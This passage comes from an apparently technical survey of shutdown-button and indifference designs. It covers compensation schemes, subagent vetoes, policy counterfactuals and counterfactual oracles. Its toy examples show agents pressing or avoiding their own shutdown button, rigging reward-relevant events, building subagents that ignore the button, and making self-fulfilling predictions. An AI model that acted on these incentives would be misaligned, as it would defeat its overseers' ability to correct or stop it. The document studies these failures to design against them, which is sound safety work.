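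But 10 is also the compensation that the designers fixed at the start. The correction takes the robot's model of the world as it stood before the observation, overwrites the state of the button, and averages over everything else the robot might have observed, including the traffic news. The robot therefore receives 10 for a press after either kind of news, and it behaves as it did with the fixed compensation. The intervention removes the news management but not the self-pausing, because the device still raises the robot's expected score, though only to 11.35 instead of 13.75.

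Causal indifference, the proposal in *Human Control*, doesn't have this problem, because it scores a plan only by two expectations of this kind. The device changes neither, so building it would be a waste. But under the correction, the robot gets its utility in the world where it actually ends up, and the device helps determine which of the two payments it gets there.

For an agent that acts many times, the designers could recalculate the correction at every step from the history so far. The robot could then profit only from news that arrives in the same step as the button press. Another proposal from the same discussion also covers that case by paying the agent, after a press, the most that it could still have earned from its task, given everything it has just observed. The delivery robot would receive 6 or 14, as it does when the compensation is calculated at the press. This agent plans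 as if a press would leave its goal unchanged, whereas the agent of Soares and colleagues plans as if no press will come.

The intervention also exposes an agent to bad deals. Suppose the robot knows that the operators are about to press the button. A stranger offers to take 1 from it now and pay back 2 if the button's status reads "not pressed". The robot is certain to lose 1, but it accepts because its compensation is calculated from a hypothetical world in which the status reads "not pressed" and the deal earns it 1. It would refuse if the deal depended on whether a person had physically pushed the button, because overwriting the status doesn't change what the person did. Holtman's calculation avoids this problem because it leaves the button pressed and changes only the reward that the hypothetical agent pursues.

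### Paperclips, staples and a sleeping agent

A similar problem came up in the discussion of *Double indifference is better indifference*, a post about agents whose goals people may change while the agents are running. A reader imagined an AI that makes paperclips unless a button switches its goal to staples. The AI receives between 1 and 10 units of material, with each number equally likely. It may then press the button before making one object from each unit. Its objective takes the average result when the goal is paperclips and the average result when the goal is staples, and weights the two equally, however often each goal occurs.

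If the AI ignores the amount of material when deciding whether to press the button, it scores 5.5. If it presses only when it has 10 units, the staple average is 10 and the paperclip average is 5, so it scores 7.5. The score weights the two averages equally, even though the AI draws 10 units only one time in ten.

The post's author replied that compensation doesn't have this flaw, because the payment depends on how much material the AI has. With 3 units it expects 3 whether or not it presses the button, and with 10 units it expects 10. This works because the payment is calculated when the AI presses the button, and by then it knows how much material it has.

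The reader then changed the example so that the AI doesn't know. In the new version it builds a subagent and goes to sleep, and the subagent receives the material and controls the button. The material is good only for paperclips, but after a press the subagent can make 42 staples without it. If the subagent never presses the button, the AI expects 5.5. Suppose instead that the AI builds a subagent that presses whenever it receives 5 units or fewer. When there is no press, the subagent has between 6 and 10 units, or 8 on average. After a press, the AI gets 42 for the staples, loses the 42 it expected from them and gains the 8 it would have expected from paperclips:

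½ × 8 + ½ × (42 + 8 − 42) = 8.

This is also news management. Waiting until the button press to calculate the payment doesn't help if the agent whose expectations determine the payment was paused when the news arrived.

The post's author resolved this by choosing a different reference event. Pressing the button starts a process that changes the AI's goal, and this process has a small chance of failing. After a press, the AI receives what it would have expected if somebody had pressed the button and the change had failed. The subagent presses only when it has between 1 and 5 units, so after a failed change it would make 3 paperclips on average. The AI now expects

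½ × 8 + ½ × 3 = 5.5,

which is no better than never pressing.

Put another way, each press tosses a coin that lands heads once in a billion times. The button works only on tails, and the AI plans as if the coin will land heads. The AI can't affect the coin, so conditioning on heads gives the same answer as intervening to set it to heads. Armstrong's 2010 construction relied on a random event for the same reason.

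The repair also works if the delivery robot has to set up its device before the news arrives. With the device, the probability of bad news followed by a press is 0.5, and the probability of good news followed by a press is 0.1. If the presses failed, the task would be worth (0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 14) / 0.6, or about 7.3 on average. The robot receives this amount with probability 0.6 and 14 with probability 0.4, for an expected value of 10. It therefore loses 0.25 by setting up the device and gains nothing. But the AI still ignores the possibility that its goal will change, and as a participant in the discussion pointed out, it will bet against such a change at any odds.

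### Is the narrow problem solved?

The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, present the shutdown problem as unsolved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, also wrote *Corrigibility* with others. The resources describe an imaginary computer scientist who keeps proposing ways to make an AI switch from one utility to another when a button is pressed. One proposal scales the two utilities so that the AI expects the same amount from each. This works at first, but after a setback the AI expects less from its task and presses the button itself, as the delivery robot does when its payment is fixed.

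The scientist's next idea, which the resources leave unspecified, is equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. The AI then has an incentive to terrify its user into pressing the button after every setback, because if setbacks always lead to presses, and presses are impossible, then setbacks must be impossible too. This is a form of news management. The resources add that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but "nobody came up with a really good idea". They also acknowledge that the problem has received far less effort than, say, string theory.

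One reader replied that calculating the payment at the moment of the press already solved the narrow problem completely. The reader illustrated this with the story of Bob and Alice, and asked why the book treated the problem as open. The reader also argued that the button doesn't need any special ability to calculate, because the designers can write the payment for every time and place into Bob's utility from the start, or an actuary can work it out afterwards.

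The reply is right on the narrow question. When the payment is calculated at the time of the press, a setback reduces the payment as much as it reduces the value of carrying on, so the AI has no reason to press the button or to terrify anyone. That argument applies to an AI that treats a press as impossible. An AI that expects presses, but plans as if they won't change its goal, still counts a setback followed by a press as a setback. A footnote in the resources also makes a more cautious claim than the main text, only that the failure has appeared in some proposed ideas.

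However, the resources require more than a neutral attitude to the button. The AI must also keep the switching code when it is able to delete it, and put the same button on every robot it builds. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a later attempt at the same problem, similarly seeks an agent that doesn't want to manipulate the button, that responds to it, and that wants the agents it creates, and any agents they create, to behave in the same way. It describes roughly this combination as the one that gave the most trouble to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky worked on the problem. A payment calculated at the press provides the first two features but not the third, because such an agent won't accept a loss to put a button on its subagents. Holtman's extra penalty only partly corrects this.

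The neutral attitude also has a drawback, because it makes the agent less competent. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) requires an agent to leave the button alone, obey it, and pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press, even when they lose something by doing so. The reply's solution avoids that behaviour by giving up some competence, as Bob does when he refuses to prepare for a press. It therefore solves the problem of switching an agent's goals without the agent trying to cause or prevent the switch, but not the larger problem that the resources describe.

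Other participants in the 2025 discussion argued that the difficulty may come from modelling an AI as a maximiser of expected utility, a description that fits people, animals and language models poorly. A defender of the model answered that there is no better theory of rational agents to replace it. Another participant thought that an agent without a utility function might be the best approach, but that designing one would probably be harder than finding a clever fix for an agent that has one.

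### Calculations that the agent can influence

A payment calculated when the button is pressed must take into account what the robot knows. Suppose the delivery robot's operators calculate the payment without having heard the traffic news. They will pay 10 for a press, and the robot will press its own button after bad news, just as it did under the fixed payment. One criticism of Holtman's model is that it lets the agent observe everything at every step, which rules out this gap in information.

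The designers could let the robot make the calculation itself, since it knows everything that it has learned. But then it may be able to gain by changing its own predictions. Suppose that after bad news it can spend 0.5 to make its predictor report 12 instead of 6 for the rest of the task. By its present estimate, it then expects

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 − 0.5 = 6.7,

compared with 6 if it leaves the predictor alone. This is the problem that *Double indifference is better indifference* set out to solve. The post observes that an agent wouldn't ruin its predictor completely, because it will need it for later decisions, but could still twist it a little.

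The post's solution is a second layer of compensation. When the agent changes its predictor, it gives up the future payments that the new predictor would award and receives the ones that the old predictor would have awarded. The delivery robot would get 6 for a press, as before, and would have wasted 0.5. The second layer covers only the compensation, so an agent can still benefit from a more accurate predictor in the rest of its work. The post also shows that ordinary compensation is enough if the agent never expects its later estimates to differ, on average, from its present ones.

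Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect as deliberate tampering. To defend against the device that sabotages the hypothetical factory, Holtman considered surrounding the agent's computer with shielding and noise generators, so that no device could detect which reward function it stored. But an agent with a flawed understanding of physics might believe that a detector would work despite these defences. It would then build the detector and collect a larger payment, because the agent's own model determines the payment. Partly for this reason, Holtman preferred to change the hypothetical world instead.

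### Gains that come before the press

Even a correct payment covers only what the agent loses when the button is pressed. It doesn't cancel reasons the task may give the agent to touch the button. If dismantling the button gave the delivery robot a spare part worth 0.7 to its deliveries, blocking a press would leave it 0.2 better off. Holtman's factory agent responded the same way to small gains in production.

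Besides making interference expensive, Holtman suggests a safety zone around the agent's computer and the equipment that receives shutdown messages. The task reward would penalise the agent as soon as any object entered the zone. The agent might still find loopholes in the zone's definition, and a clever attacker might create conditions in which the task rewards tampering. Holtman considers an attack that gets the agent to disable the button silently the most dangerous, and so advises making silent disabling as costly as possible.

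An agent can also avoid the button without touching it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* studies this in a game where a robot tries to learn what a human wants from the human's instructions. The robot has a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its reward function, which can make a very harmful action look valuable. In half of those cases, the human's preferences mean that they lose 50 from the action, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so without a way to stop the robot they lose on average whatever they do.

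In the next version, the robot must obey a shutdown instruction when it is in a "button state", where shutdown is available. The human can now tell the robot to take the safe option and shut it down if it disobeys, and expects a payoff of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the button state if there is a path around it. A large fixed reward for shutting down doesn't help, because a robot that works correctly then shuts down too and the human gets nothing.

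The paper then sets the payment for shutting down to the utility the robot would expect once it has reached the button state. If avoiding that state would give the robot slightly less utility, it enters the state and the human can stop it. If avoiding the state would give it slightly more, the robot does so, and no strategy gives the human a positive expected result. The paper considers a slight gain from avoiding the state just as realistic as a slight loss, since the robot might find another use for the physical or computing resources that the button takes up.

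The same thing can happen to the delivery robot when its payment is calculated at the press. Suppose that after good news the robot can either drive past the operators, who can press the button, or take a back road where they can't reach it. The first route is worth 14 whether or not they press. If the back road is worth 14.1, the robot takes it, and the operators lose the use of the button even though the robot isn't trying to avoid it.

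Holtman thinks it is typically not very difficult to make tampering unattractive to the agent, which is a more optimistic view than the one in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. This is plausible for a button that the designers build themselves, but less plausible for routes, because the designers would have to ensure that every path out of the operators' reach was worse than some path within it.

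The paper also considers giving the robot, when it shuts down, the utility it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown. If this keeps the robot exactly indifferent to shutdown, its preferences often don't determine what it does. The designers could break ties by having it defer to the human, but it would then defer whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy. The paper leaves the problem unresolved and calls for a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, and an agent with a slight incentive to keep it.

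## Rewards tied to what a default policy would have caused

With compensation, an agent can still influence an event, but an adjustment to its reward cancels whatever it would gain by doing so. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe methods that need no compensation. The designer replaces the riggable event that the reward depends on with a related unriggable one.

To state the condition formally, they give each event X an indicator I_X. It is 1 if X happened, 0 if it didn't, and a probability in between if even the complete history of the agent's observations and actions leaves the matter open. X is unriggable if

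E(I_X | *h*, π) = E(I_X | *h*, π′)

for every history *h* and every pair of policies π and π′.

### The wristband robot

In the concert example, a robot starts the evening at the door. Half the customers are adults, and two thirds of all customers look like the age group they belong to. The robot can give a customer a wristband, refuse them one, or check their identity card, which always gives the right answer but lowers the robot's reward by 1. Staff then check 1 per cent of customers at random, correct any wrong decision and deduct 1 from the robot's reward for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 for each drink served to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink served to someone without one.

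If only the door counted, the robot would judge by appearance. A customer who looks adult is underage one time in three, and staff catch one mistake in a hundred, so giving this customer a wristband costs 1/300 on average. Refusing costs 2/300. If only the bar counted, the robot would serve exactly the people with wristbands. Both policies suit the managers, but a robot that maximises the sum of the two rewards compares

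judging by appearance: 1/2 − 1/300 ≈ 0.50;

giving everyone a wristband: 199/200 − 1/200 = 0.99.

The agent gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks later. The event "the customer has a wristband" is riggable, and the bar reward gives the agent an incentive to rig it.

### When an unriggable event is not enough

An agent can sometimes exploit an event without changing its probability. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and the agent is then rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards but not the colours. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 1/2 with or without the swap, so the event is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded when it loses, and losing on purpose is much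 easier than winning.

To rule this out, they define a stronger condition for agents that learn their reward function as they go. A learning process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | *h*) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | *h*),

where R is a reward function and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The environment alone determines how likely each reward function is, and the agent's history only provides evidence about which environment it is in.

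For example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1, and adopts the career that parent names. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks its own reward function by picking a parent, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks. The process is then unriggable, but the child still influences it, because its choice of parent determines the career whenever the two disagree. If the parents always agree, the child can only learn an answer that already exists, so the process is uninfluenceable.

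A riggable process can make an agent sacrifice reward by choosing an action that scores lower than another under every reward function. Suppose the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor, even though asking the father would have scored higher under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

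They also tested the example with a robot that learned by trial and error on a small grid. The reward was 10 for collecting money if the robot's career was banker, and 1 for collecting a stethoscope if it was doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The standard agent learned its career from the first parent it reached, and gave the two careers equal weight if it asked neither. The counterfactual agent's career was whatever the mother would have said. The table lists both agents' scores, calculated using the mother's answer.

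| What the parents would say | What the standard agent did | Standard agent's reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, though it knew her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, but always the same one | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

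In the second row, the standard agent knew that either parent would say "doctor". By not asking, it kept a half-share in the banker's reward, which it valued at 4.9.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The reverse isn't always true, but for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, provided the set of environments is large enough. For the parents who answer independently, the constructed process needs some odd reward functions. If both parents would say "banker", for example, the child gets one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The original and constructed processes lead to the same behaviour, so an uninfluenceable process doesn't make an agent safe unless the designer has also matched each environment with a sensible reward function.

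### What the default policy would have caused

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the counterfactual method with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. But if the goal is what the envelope would have contained had nobody turned the agent on, writing a message achieves nothing, because it provides no information about those contents.

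For the wristband robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke replace "has a wristband" with "would have a wristband if the robot always checked identity cards". They call this a policy counterfactual. For a default policy π₀, the probability of the new event Y is

P(Y | *h*) = Σ P(*s* | *h*) × P(X | *s*, π₀),

where the sum runs over the possible starting states *s*. The robot's later actions can tell it more about the starting state but can't change it, so Y is unriggable. Here the starting state is the customer's age. Since a card check is always right, Y amounts to "the customer is an adult".

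A drink for someone who looks adult is now worth 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3, and a drink for someone who looks underage is worth −1/3. Giving a wristband to someone who looks underage doesn't change the drink's value and only risks a fine. The robot therefore gives wristbands and drinks to customers who look adult. The default policy, which would earn it −1 per customer, serves only as the reference point, so the robot never has to follow it.

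The drawback is that the method ignores people's actual decisions. Suppose a manager takes the wristband off an adult who has had too much to drink. A card check at the door would have given this customer a wristband, so the robot keeps serving them. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method doesn't suit designers who want to control the agent through the real event. Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learned rewards: if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They also have to choose the default policy, and a default such as "had nobody turned the agent on" raises the same difficulties as defining a no-op.

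### Scoring only the customers whom staff check

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a causal counterfactual so that the real wristband determines who gets a drink. It replaces the riggable event with two unriggable ones, which in the example are "staff checked this customer and found a valid card" and "staff checked this customer and found none". A drink earns a reward of 1 in the first case, -1 in the second, and 0 if nobody checked.

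At the door, a customer who looks adult has a 2/300 chance of being an adult whom staff will check. Staff correct the wristband of everyone they check, so the robot can get an expected reward of 2/300 from this customer's drink by serving only people with wristbands, whatever it does at the door. Only the fines can influence its decision at the door, so it judges by appearance.

Suppose a customer at the bar has a wristband and the robot has received no fine. The chance that staff checked the customer and found a valid card is 2/299, and the chance that they checked and found no valid card is zero, because they would have removed the wristband. The robot can therefore only gain by serving this customer, whereas it can only lose by serving a customer who has no wristband.

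The replacement events have to meet strict conditions:

- "Checked, with a valid card" must never be more probable than the lowest probability of a wristband that any policy could bring about, and the same goes for "checked, without one" and having no wristband. If managers also took wristbands from drunk adults, the example would break this rule, because some customers with valid cards would have no wristband.
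- At least one of the two events must remain possible after every history. If the robot could see whom staff had checked, it would know that its drinks reward was zero for 99 customers in 100, and nothing would guide its decision to serve them.
- Each event must be statistically independent of the reward it multiplies. Strictly, the example meets this condition only once the robot is at the bar. Over the whole evening, a robot that serves people with wristbands makes drinks and valid cards go together. The example still works because staff correct the wristband in every case that counts.

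A shutdown button is harder to fit into this scheme. *All the indifference designs*, a survey of these methods, finds a problem with having the agent plan as if a press will fail to change its goal. The designers wanted to compare a press with a decision not to press, but people who have tried and failed to change an agent may behave very differently from people who were content to leave it alone. The agent may therefore value its options differently in the two cases.

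The survey prefers a method that moves the weights on the two goals back to a default. Suppose the button has a 30 per cent chance of being pressed by default, and the agent raises this to 50 per cent. The simplest correction moves 0.2 of weight from the new goal to the old one, whether or not the button is pressed. After a press, the new goal has a weight of 0.8 and the old one 0.2. With no press, the weights are −0.2 and 1.2. The expected weight of the new goal is back at 0.3, but if nobody presses the button, the agent gains by doing badly at the new goal. The designer can keep the weights between 0 and 1, but this requires more complicated corrections. The method also fixes only the expected weights, and that did not protect the chess player.

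### Acting as if an event were impossible

A designer may instead want an agent to behave as if some event Z will never happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief. The agent keeps its accurate beliefs, but its reward becomes

*c* × I_Z + R × (1 − I_Z),

so that it receives a constant *c* if Z happens. Under a policy π, it expects

*c* × P(Z) + P(not Z) × E(R | not Z, π).

If Z is unriggable, neither probability depends on the policy, so the agent can only improve the last factor. It therefore chooses as if it were certain that Z won't happen. The value of *c* makes no difference in this case, but if the agent could cause Z, a high *c* would lead it to pause itself.

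For the wristband robot, let Z be "staff don't check this customer" and let *c* be 0. The robot then acts as if staff will check everyone and remove any wristband it gives to an underage customer. Under the formula, each card check by the robot also lowers its reward by 1/100 on average instead of 1, but judging by appearance lowers it by only 1/300, so the robot still doesn't check cards.

Like the compensated agent with its paperclip bet, an agent of this kind will bet against Z at any odds and won't give up anything to prepare for it.

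The imagined case can be strange as well as unlikely. In a comment on a shutdown proposal by Thornley, a reader objected to agents that must suppose people left them running despite egregiously bad behaviour. Reasoning from such an implausible premise can lead to odd conclusions. Using a random event avoids this particular problem, because the agent can't infer anything about the event's outcome from its own behaviour.

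### Changing the goal partway

Compensation can also solve the wristband problem. In what Armstrong and O'Rourke call a seamless transition, an agent pursues R until time *t* and R′ afterwards, and just after the change it receives Armstrong's compensatory reward, here written

*C* = V*(R) − V(R′, π),

where V*(R) assumes the best policy for R, and π is the agent's own policy. They prove that this agent acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it.

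R is the door reward and R′ is the bar reward. A customer with a wristband is worth 1 at the bar, and *C* subtracts that 1 when the robot changes jobs. The robot therefore gains nothing from extra wristbands, and it judges customers by appearance at the door. At the bar it judges them by their actual wristbands, with no need for replacement events.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the correction isn't stable, because an agent that deleted *C* would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less, (1 − ε) × V(R′, π), for a small ε. This lets the robot keep a fraction ε of what it earns at the bar, which restores some of the original incentive. Giving a wristband to someone who looks underage raises the expected fine by 1/300 and the chance of a sale by 297/300. If ε is above 1/297, about 0.3 per cent, the robot goes back to giving everyone a wristband.

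### Supposing that somebody wants to press the button

Several later proposals apply interventions to the shutdown button. *Stop button*, an online post, gives an AI the utility

E(B | do(somebody tries to press)) + E(V | do(nobody tries to press)),

where V is the AI's original utility and B is high if the button gets pressed and the AI shuts down soon afterwards. The formula resembles causal indifference, the proposal discussed in *Human Control*, but here the intervention sets what people try to do. The AI has to make sure that the attempt succeeds. If it locks people out of the room with the button, it loses B. If it presses the button itself when nobody wants it pressed, it loses V.

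*Stop buttons and causal graphs* shows that an intervention that sets the button instead can produce an agent that switches off when it sees a press but ignores a hand moving towards the button. The agent makes no serious effort to press the button, but it won't avoid standing on the button if somebody leaves it on the floor.

*Stop button* lists several side effects. The AI has a reason to watch people closely for any sign that they want to stop it, so that it can press the button on their behalf. It also has a reason to keep them alive, possibly in terrible conditions, because dead people can't try to press the button. It has no reason to connect the machines it builds to the button, and a slight reason to build unconnected ones in case an accident sets the button off. Because it treats people's wishes as independent of its behaviour, the threat of being stopped doesn't encourage it to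 please them.

In the comments below the post, one commenter argued that the AI would have an incentive to find out early which of the two cases it was in. Suppose a coin toss decides during training whether people will try to stop the AI. The AI could start by frightening everyone. If they tried to press the button, it would shut down, and if they didn't, it could pursue V and ignore the button. The author replied that nothing in training would teach the AI that frightening people affects what they want, so it would only watch them. The commenter thought a capable AI would understand people well enough to notice that something was overriding their normal reactions.

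The commenter eventually accepted the central idea, that an AI has no reason to deceive people about its purposes if it assumes that its actions can't affect whether they want to stop it. But the assumption is false, and the AI could discover this as soon as it left training. Others could also exploit the assumption by betting that people will want to shut the AI down once its behavior becomes frightening. The author's account of the training doesn't address either problem. A follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, looks for richer forms of control than a single button, and proposes rewarding an AI for a causal connection instead of for outcomes.

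### Two subagents with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* divides the agent into two subagents that must agree on every action. One maximises E(U_N | do(not pressed)), and the other maximises E(U_S | do(pressed)). If either objects, the agent takes a default action.

The veto addresses the building-site case in which the compensated agent failed. If the default scores 0 on both utilities, the shutdown subagent accepts machines that obey the button and vetoes those that ignore it, because they score −1,000 on U_S. Each subagent also agrees to give the other full control if the button ends up in the other's state, because it plans as if that can't happen. The whole agent therefore pursues the matching utility once the button's state is known.

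Wentworth and Lorell are least sure of their claim that the agent won't manipulate the button. One reader tested it with three equally likely situations. The button is pressed in the first and unpressed in the second, and both subagents get 0 in each. In the third, the AI controls the button, the task subagent gets 6 and the shutdown subagent gets −6. If the subagents conditioned on the state of the button, leaving it unpressed in the third situation would raise the task subagent's expectation from 0 to 3 and the shutdown subagent's from −3 to 0. Both would agree to manipulate the button, which is news management by two parties at once. Under an intervention, the task subagent expects 2 and the shutdown subagent expects −2 whatever the AI does with the button, so neither gains by manipulating it. The reader accepted this answer.

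Both subagents want an accurate reading of the button's state, because each expects the reading to favour it, but neither has a reason to keep the button within people's reach. As the same reader pointed out, a button in a guarded vault with no people near it would suit them very well. The post acknowledges that the agent wouldn't particularly care if its actions killed the operators as a side effect.

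The agent would also bet that the button is unrelated to anything people do, and lose money to anyone who knew better. Wentworth and Lorell suggested adding a third subagent that trades on accurate beliefs, but couldn't say whether it would bring back a motive to influence the button. Another reader of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* thought that a design with such losses missed the point of the original problem, which was to find an agent that accepts shutdown without acting on false beliefs.

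The veto can make the agent too cautious. If the default is to do nothing and the shutdown subagent can't improve on that, it will veto everything. Thornley raised the case of an investment that costs 1 now and returns 10 at every later step. A subagent that is certain of shutdown at the next step counts only the cost, so it vetoes the investment. The reply was that U_S needn't count these gains and losses at all. That is true, but the designer then has to choose a U_S that leads the subagent to accept ordinary investments and still reject machines that ignore the button.

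Bargaining is another difficulty. The designers would probably want the task subagent to have most of the influence, but the shutdown subagent could threaten to veto everything unless it received an equal share. If the button can be pressed at many different times, the proposal also needs a separate subagent, with its own veto, for each time. One reader thought that extending the method to other kinds of instruction would require exponentially many subagents, so that at least one would almost certainly use its veto even if each was unlikely to.

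## Oracles scored only when nobody reads the answer

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It looks safer than an agent that runs a factory or drives around a city, but people act on its answers, and their actions can make an answer come true, which makes it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Everitt and colleagues imagine an oracle that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If investors trust it enough, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the oracle gets full reward for accuracy.

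In an invented example, a magazine asks an oracle what a share's price will be in a week and prints the answer. If the answer is below 60, readers panic and the price falls to exactly 20. Otherwise the price averages 90, with a variance (average squared distance from 90) of 100. The designers penalise the oracle by the square of its error.

| Answer | Price if people read it | Average squared error if people read it | Average squared error if nobody reads it |
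|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | exactly 20 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 90 | 90 on average | 100 | 100 |

An ordinary oracle, whose answers people always read, answers 20. This answer is honest, because the price does fall to 20. An answer of 90 would have been just as honest, but the price is harder to predict when readers stay calm. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if the prediction doesn't come true.

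Not every predictor has this incentive. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples whose correct answers don't depend on its predictions. Everitt and colleagues observe that such a system keeps acting as if its answers had no effect, even after deployment. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways the incentive could still arise. The system might search for predictions that will score well, or competition might favour systems whose predictions do. A system trained only on historical data might behave differently once it knows that it can influence the outcome, and future training methods might not rely on small, gradual updates. *Predicting perverse donors* adds that a prediction could lead people to do things nobody had thought of. Whether a pure predictor would make such a prediction depends on how self-confirming the prediction is and whether the system can find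 it.

### Scoring only the hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it, which would earn it the maximum reward. Their counterfactual oracle has no use for that answer, because of the order in which things happen:

1. People ask about a quantity F that somebody can measure later, such as the share price.
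2. The oracle gives an answer *o*.
3. A random event E, called an erasure event, happens with a small probability.
4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits, records F from a source chosen in advance, and gives the oracle a score S(F, *o*).

The oracle's reward is therefore

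R = I_E × S(F, *o*),

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when the oracle gives its true expectation. The negative squared error, −(F − *o*)², is one such rule. Since only erased answers count, the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure. The answer can't affect this value, because nobody reads it when E happens.

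If the erasure probability is 1 per cent, the oracle's expected loss in the share example is 0.01 × 100 = 1 if it answers 90 and 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 if it answers 20, so it answers 90. It assigns a high probability to people reading its answer but chooses as if they won't, which makes this a case of effective disbelief.

The erasure has to be unriggable because the oracle usually isn't indifferent to it. Under negative squared error, the oracle's score averages −100 after an erasure and is 0 otherwise, so it would prevent erasures if it could. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a family of proper scoring rules that includes 2*o*F − *o*². This rule also makes 90 the best answer, but the score averages 8,100 after an erasure, so the oracle would rather have its answers erased.

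Suppose the magazine uses this second rule, and its editors try to prevent panics by treating every answer below 60 as erased. An answer of 59 is then always scored, and its average score is 2 × 59 × 90 − 59² = 7,139. An answer of 90 is scored only 1 per cent of the time, so its average is 81. The oracle will therefore answer 59, which is inaccurate and useless to the readers. The editors can still withhold alarming answers, but they must give the oracle 0 for them unless the random draw also selects them for scoring.

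The automated scorer needs protection too. It is the only thing that receives an erased answer, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the scorer. A scorer that accepts a single number is presumably easier to protect than one that interprets a page of text.

### Twin networks and imaginary erasures

Everitt and colleagues draw the two kinds of oracle as causal diagrams. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward, so the oracle can raise its reward by changing the world. For a counterfactual oracle, they use a twin network, a diagram with one copy of the world for what actually happens and another for what would have happened if nobody had read the answer. The answer affects the actual copy, but the reward depends on the answer and the counterfactual copy. No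 path runs from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Once people have read an answer, nobody can observe the counterfactual copy. The training procedure in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) avoids this problem by using a coin toss to choose between two modes. In "read mode", people read the answer and the reward is always 0. In "reward mode", people don't read the answer, and a machine later compares it with the correct one.

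Holtman's oracle in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* plans with a model in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which text would best predict what happens in that model, then shows the text on a real screen. Because erasures are needed only in the model, the oracle doesn't have to withhold any real answers.

But the system has to know how people would react to a blank screen, which they never see in practice. Holtman suggests that the designers could actually erase some answers as a form of exploration, or that the system could learn from occasions when people got an answer to an unrelated question, which gave them as little information as a blank screen would have.

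Without good evidence, a mistake in the model could produce an outcome that seems to confirm it. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a blank screen would alarm the magazine's readers and bring the share price down to 20. The oracle answers 20, the readers panic, and the price falls to 20. The forecast looks accurate, so the designers have no reason to suspect the model. A real erasure would expose the mistake, because the price would stay near 90.

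### How much an oracle can learn from erasures

With an erasure rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 questions produce only about 100 scored answers. Raising the rate to 10 per cent would produce about 1,000, but people would then lose one answer in ten. Armstrong and O'Rourke get more scored answers from each erasure by letting it cover many questions and adding the scores together. If people asked 50 questions at a time, 100 erasures would yield 5,000 scored answers.

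One test of the design used a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw a company's forecast, that company made 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased unread, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the forecasts that people saw.

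For example, a company that would have made 6 without a forecast makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 when people read a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have stayed correct after publication, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. More training can't close this gap, because the network already predicts correctly what it was trained to predict.

The design also restricts what people can ask. After an erasure, someone has to be able to measure the correct answer without having read the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if people test the treatment when an erasure happens. They may be unwilling to test an expensive or risky treatment without the oracle's advice.

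### Second oracles and other influences after an erasure

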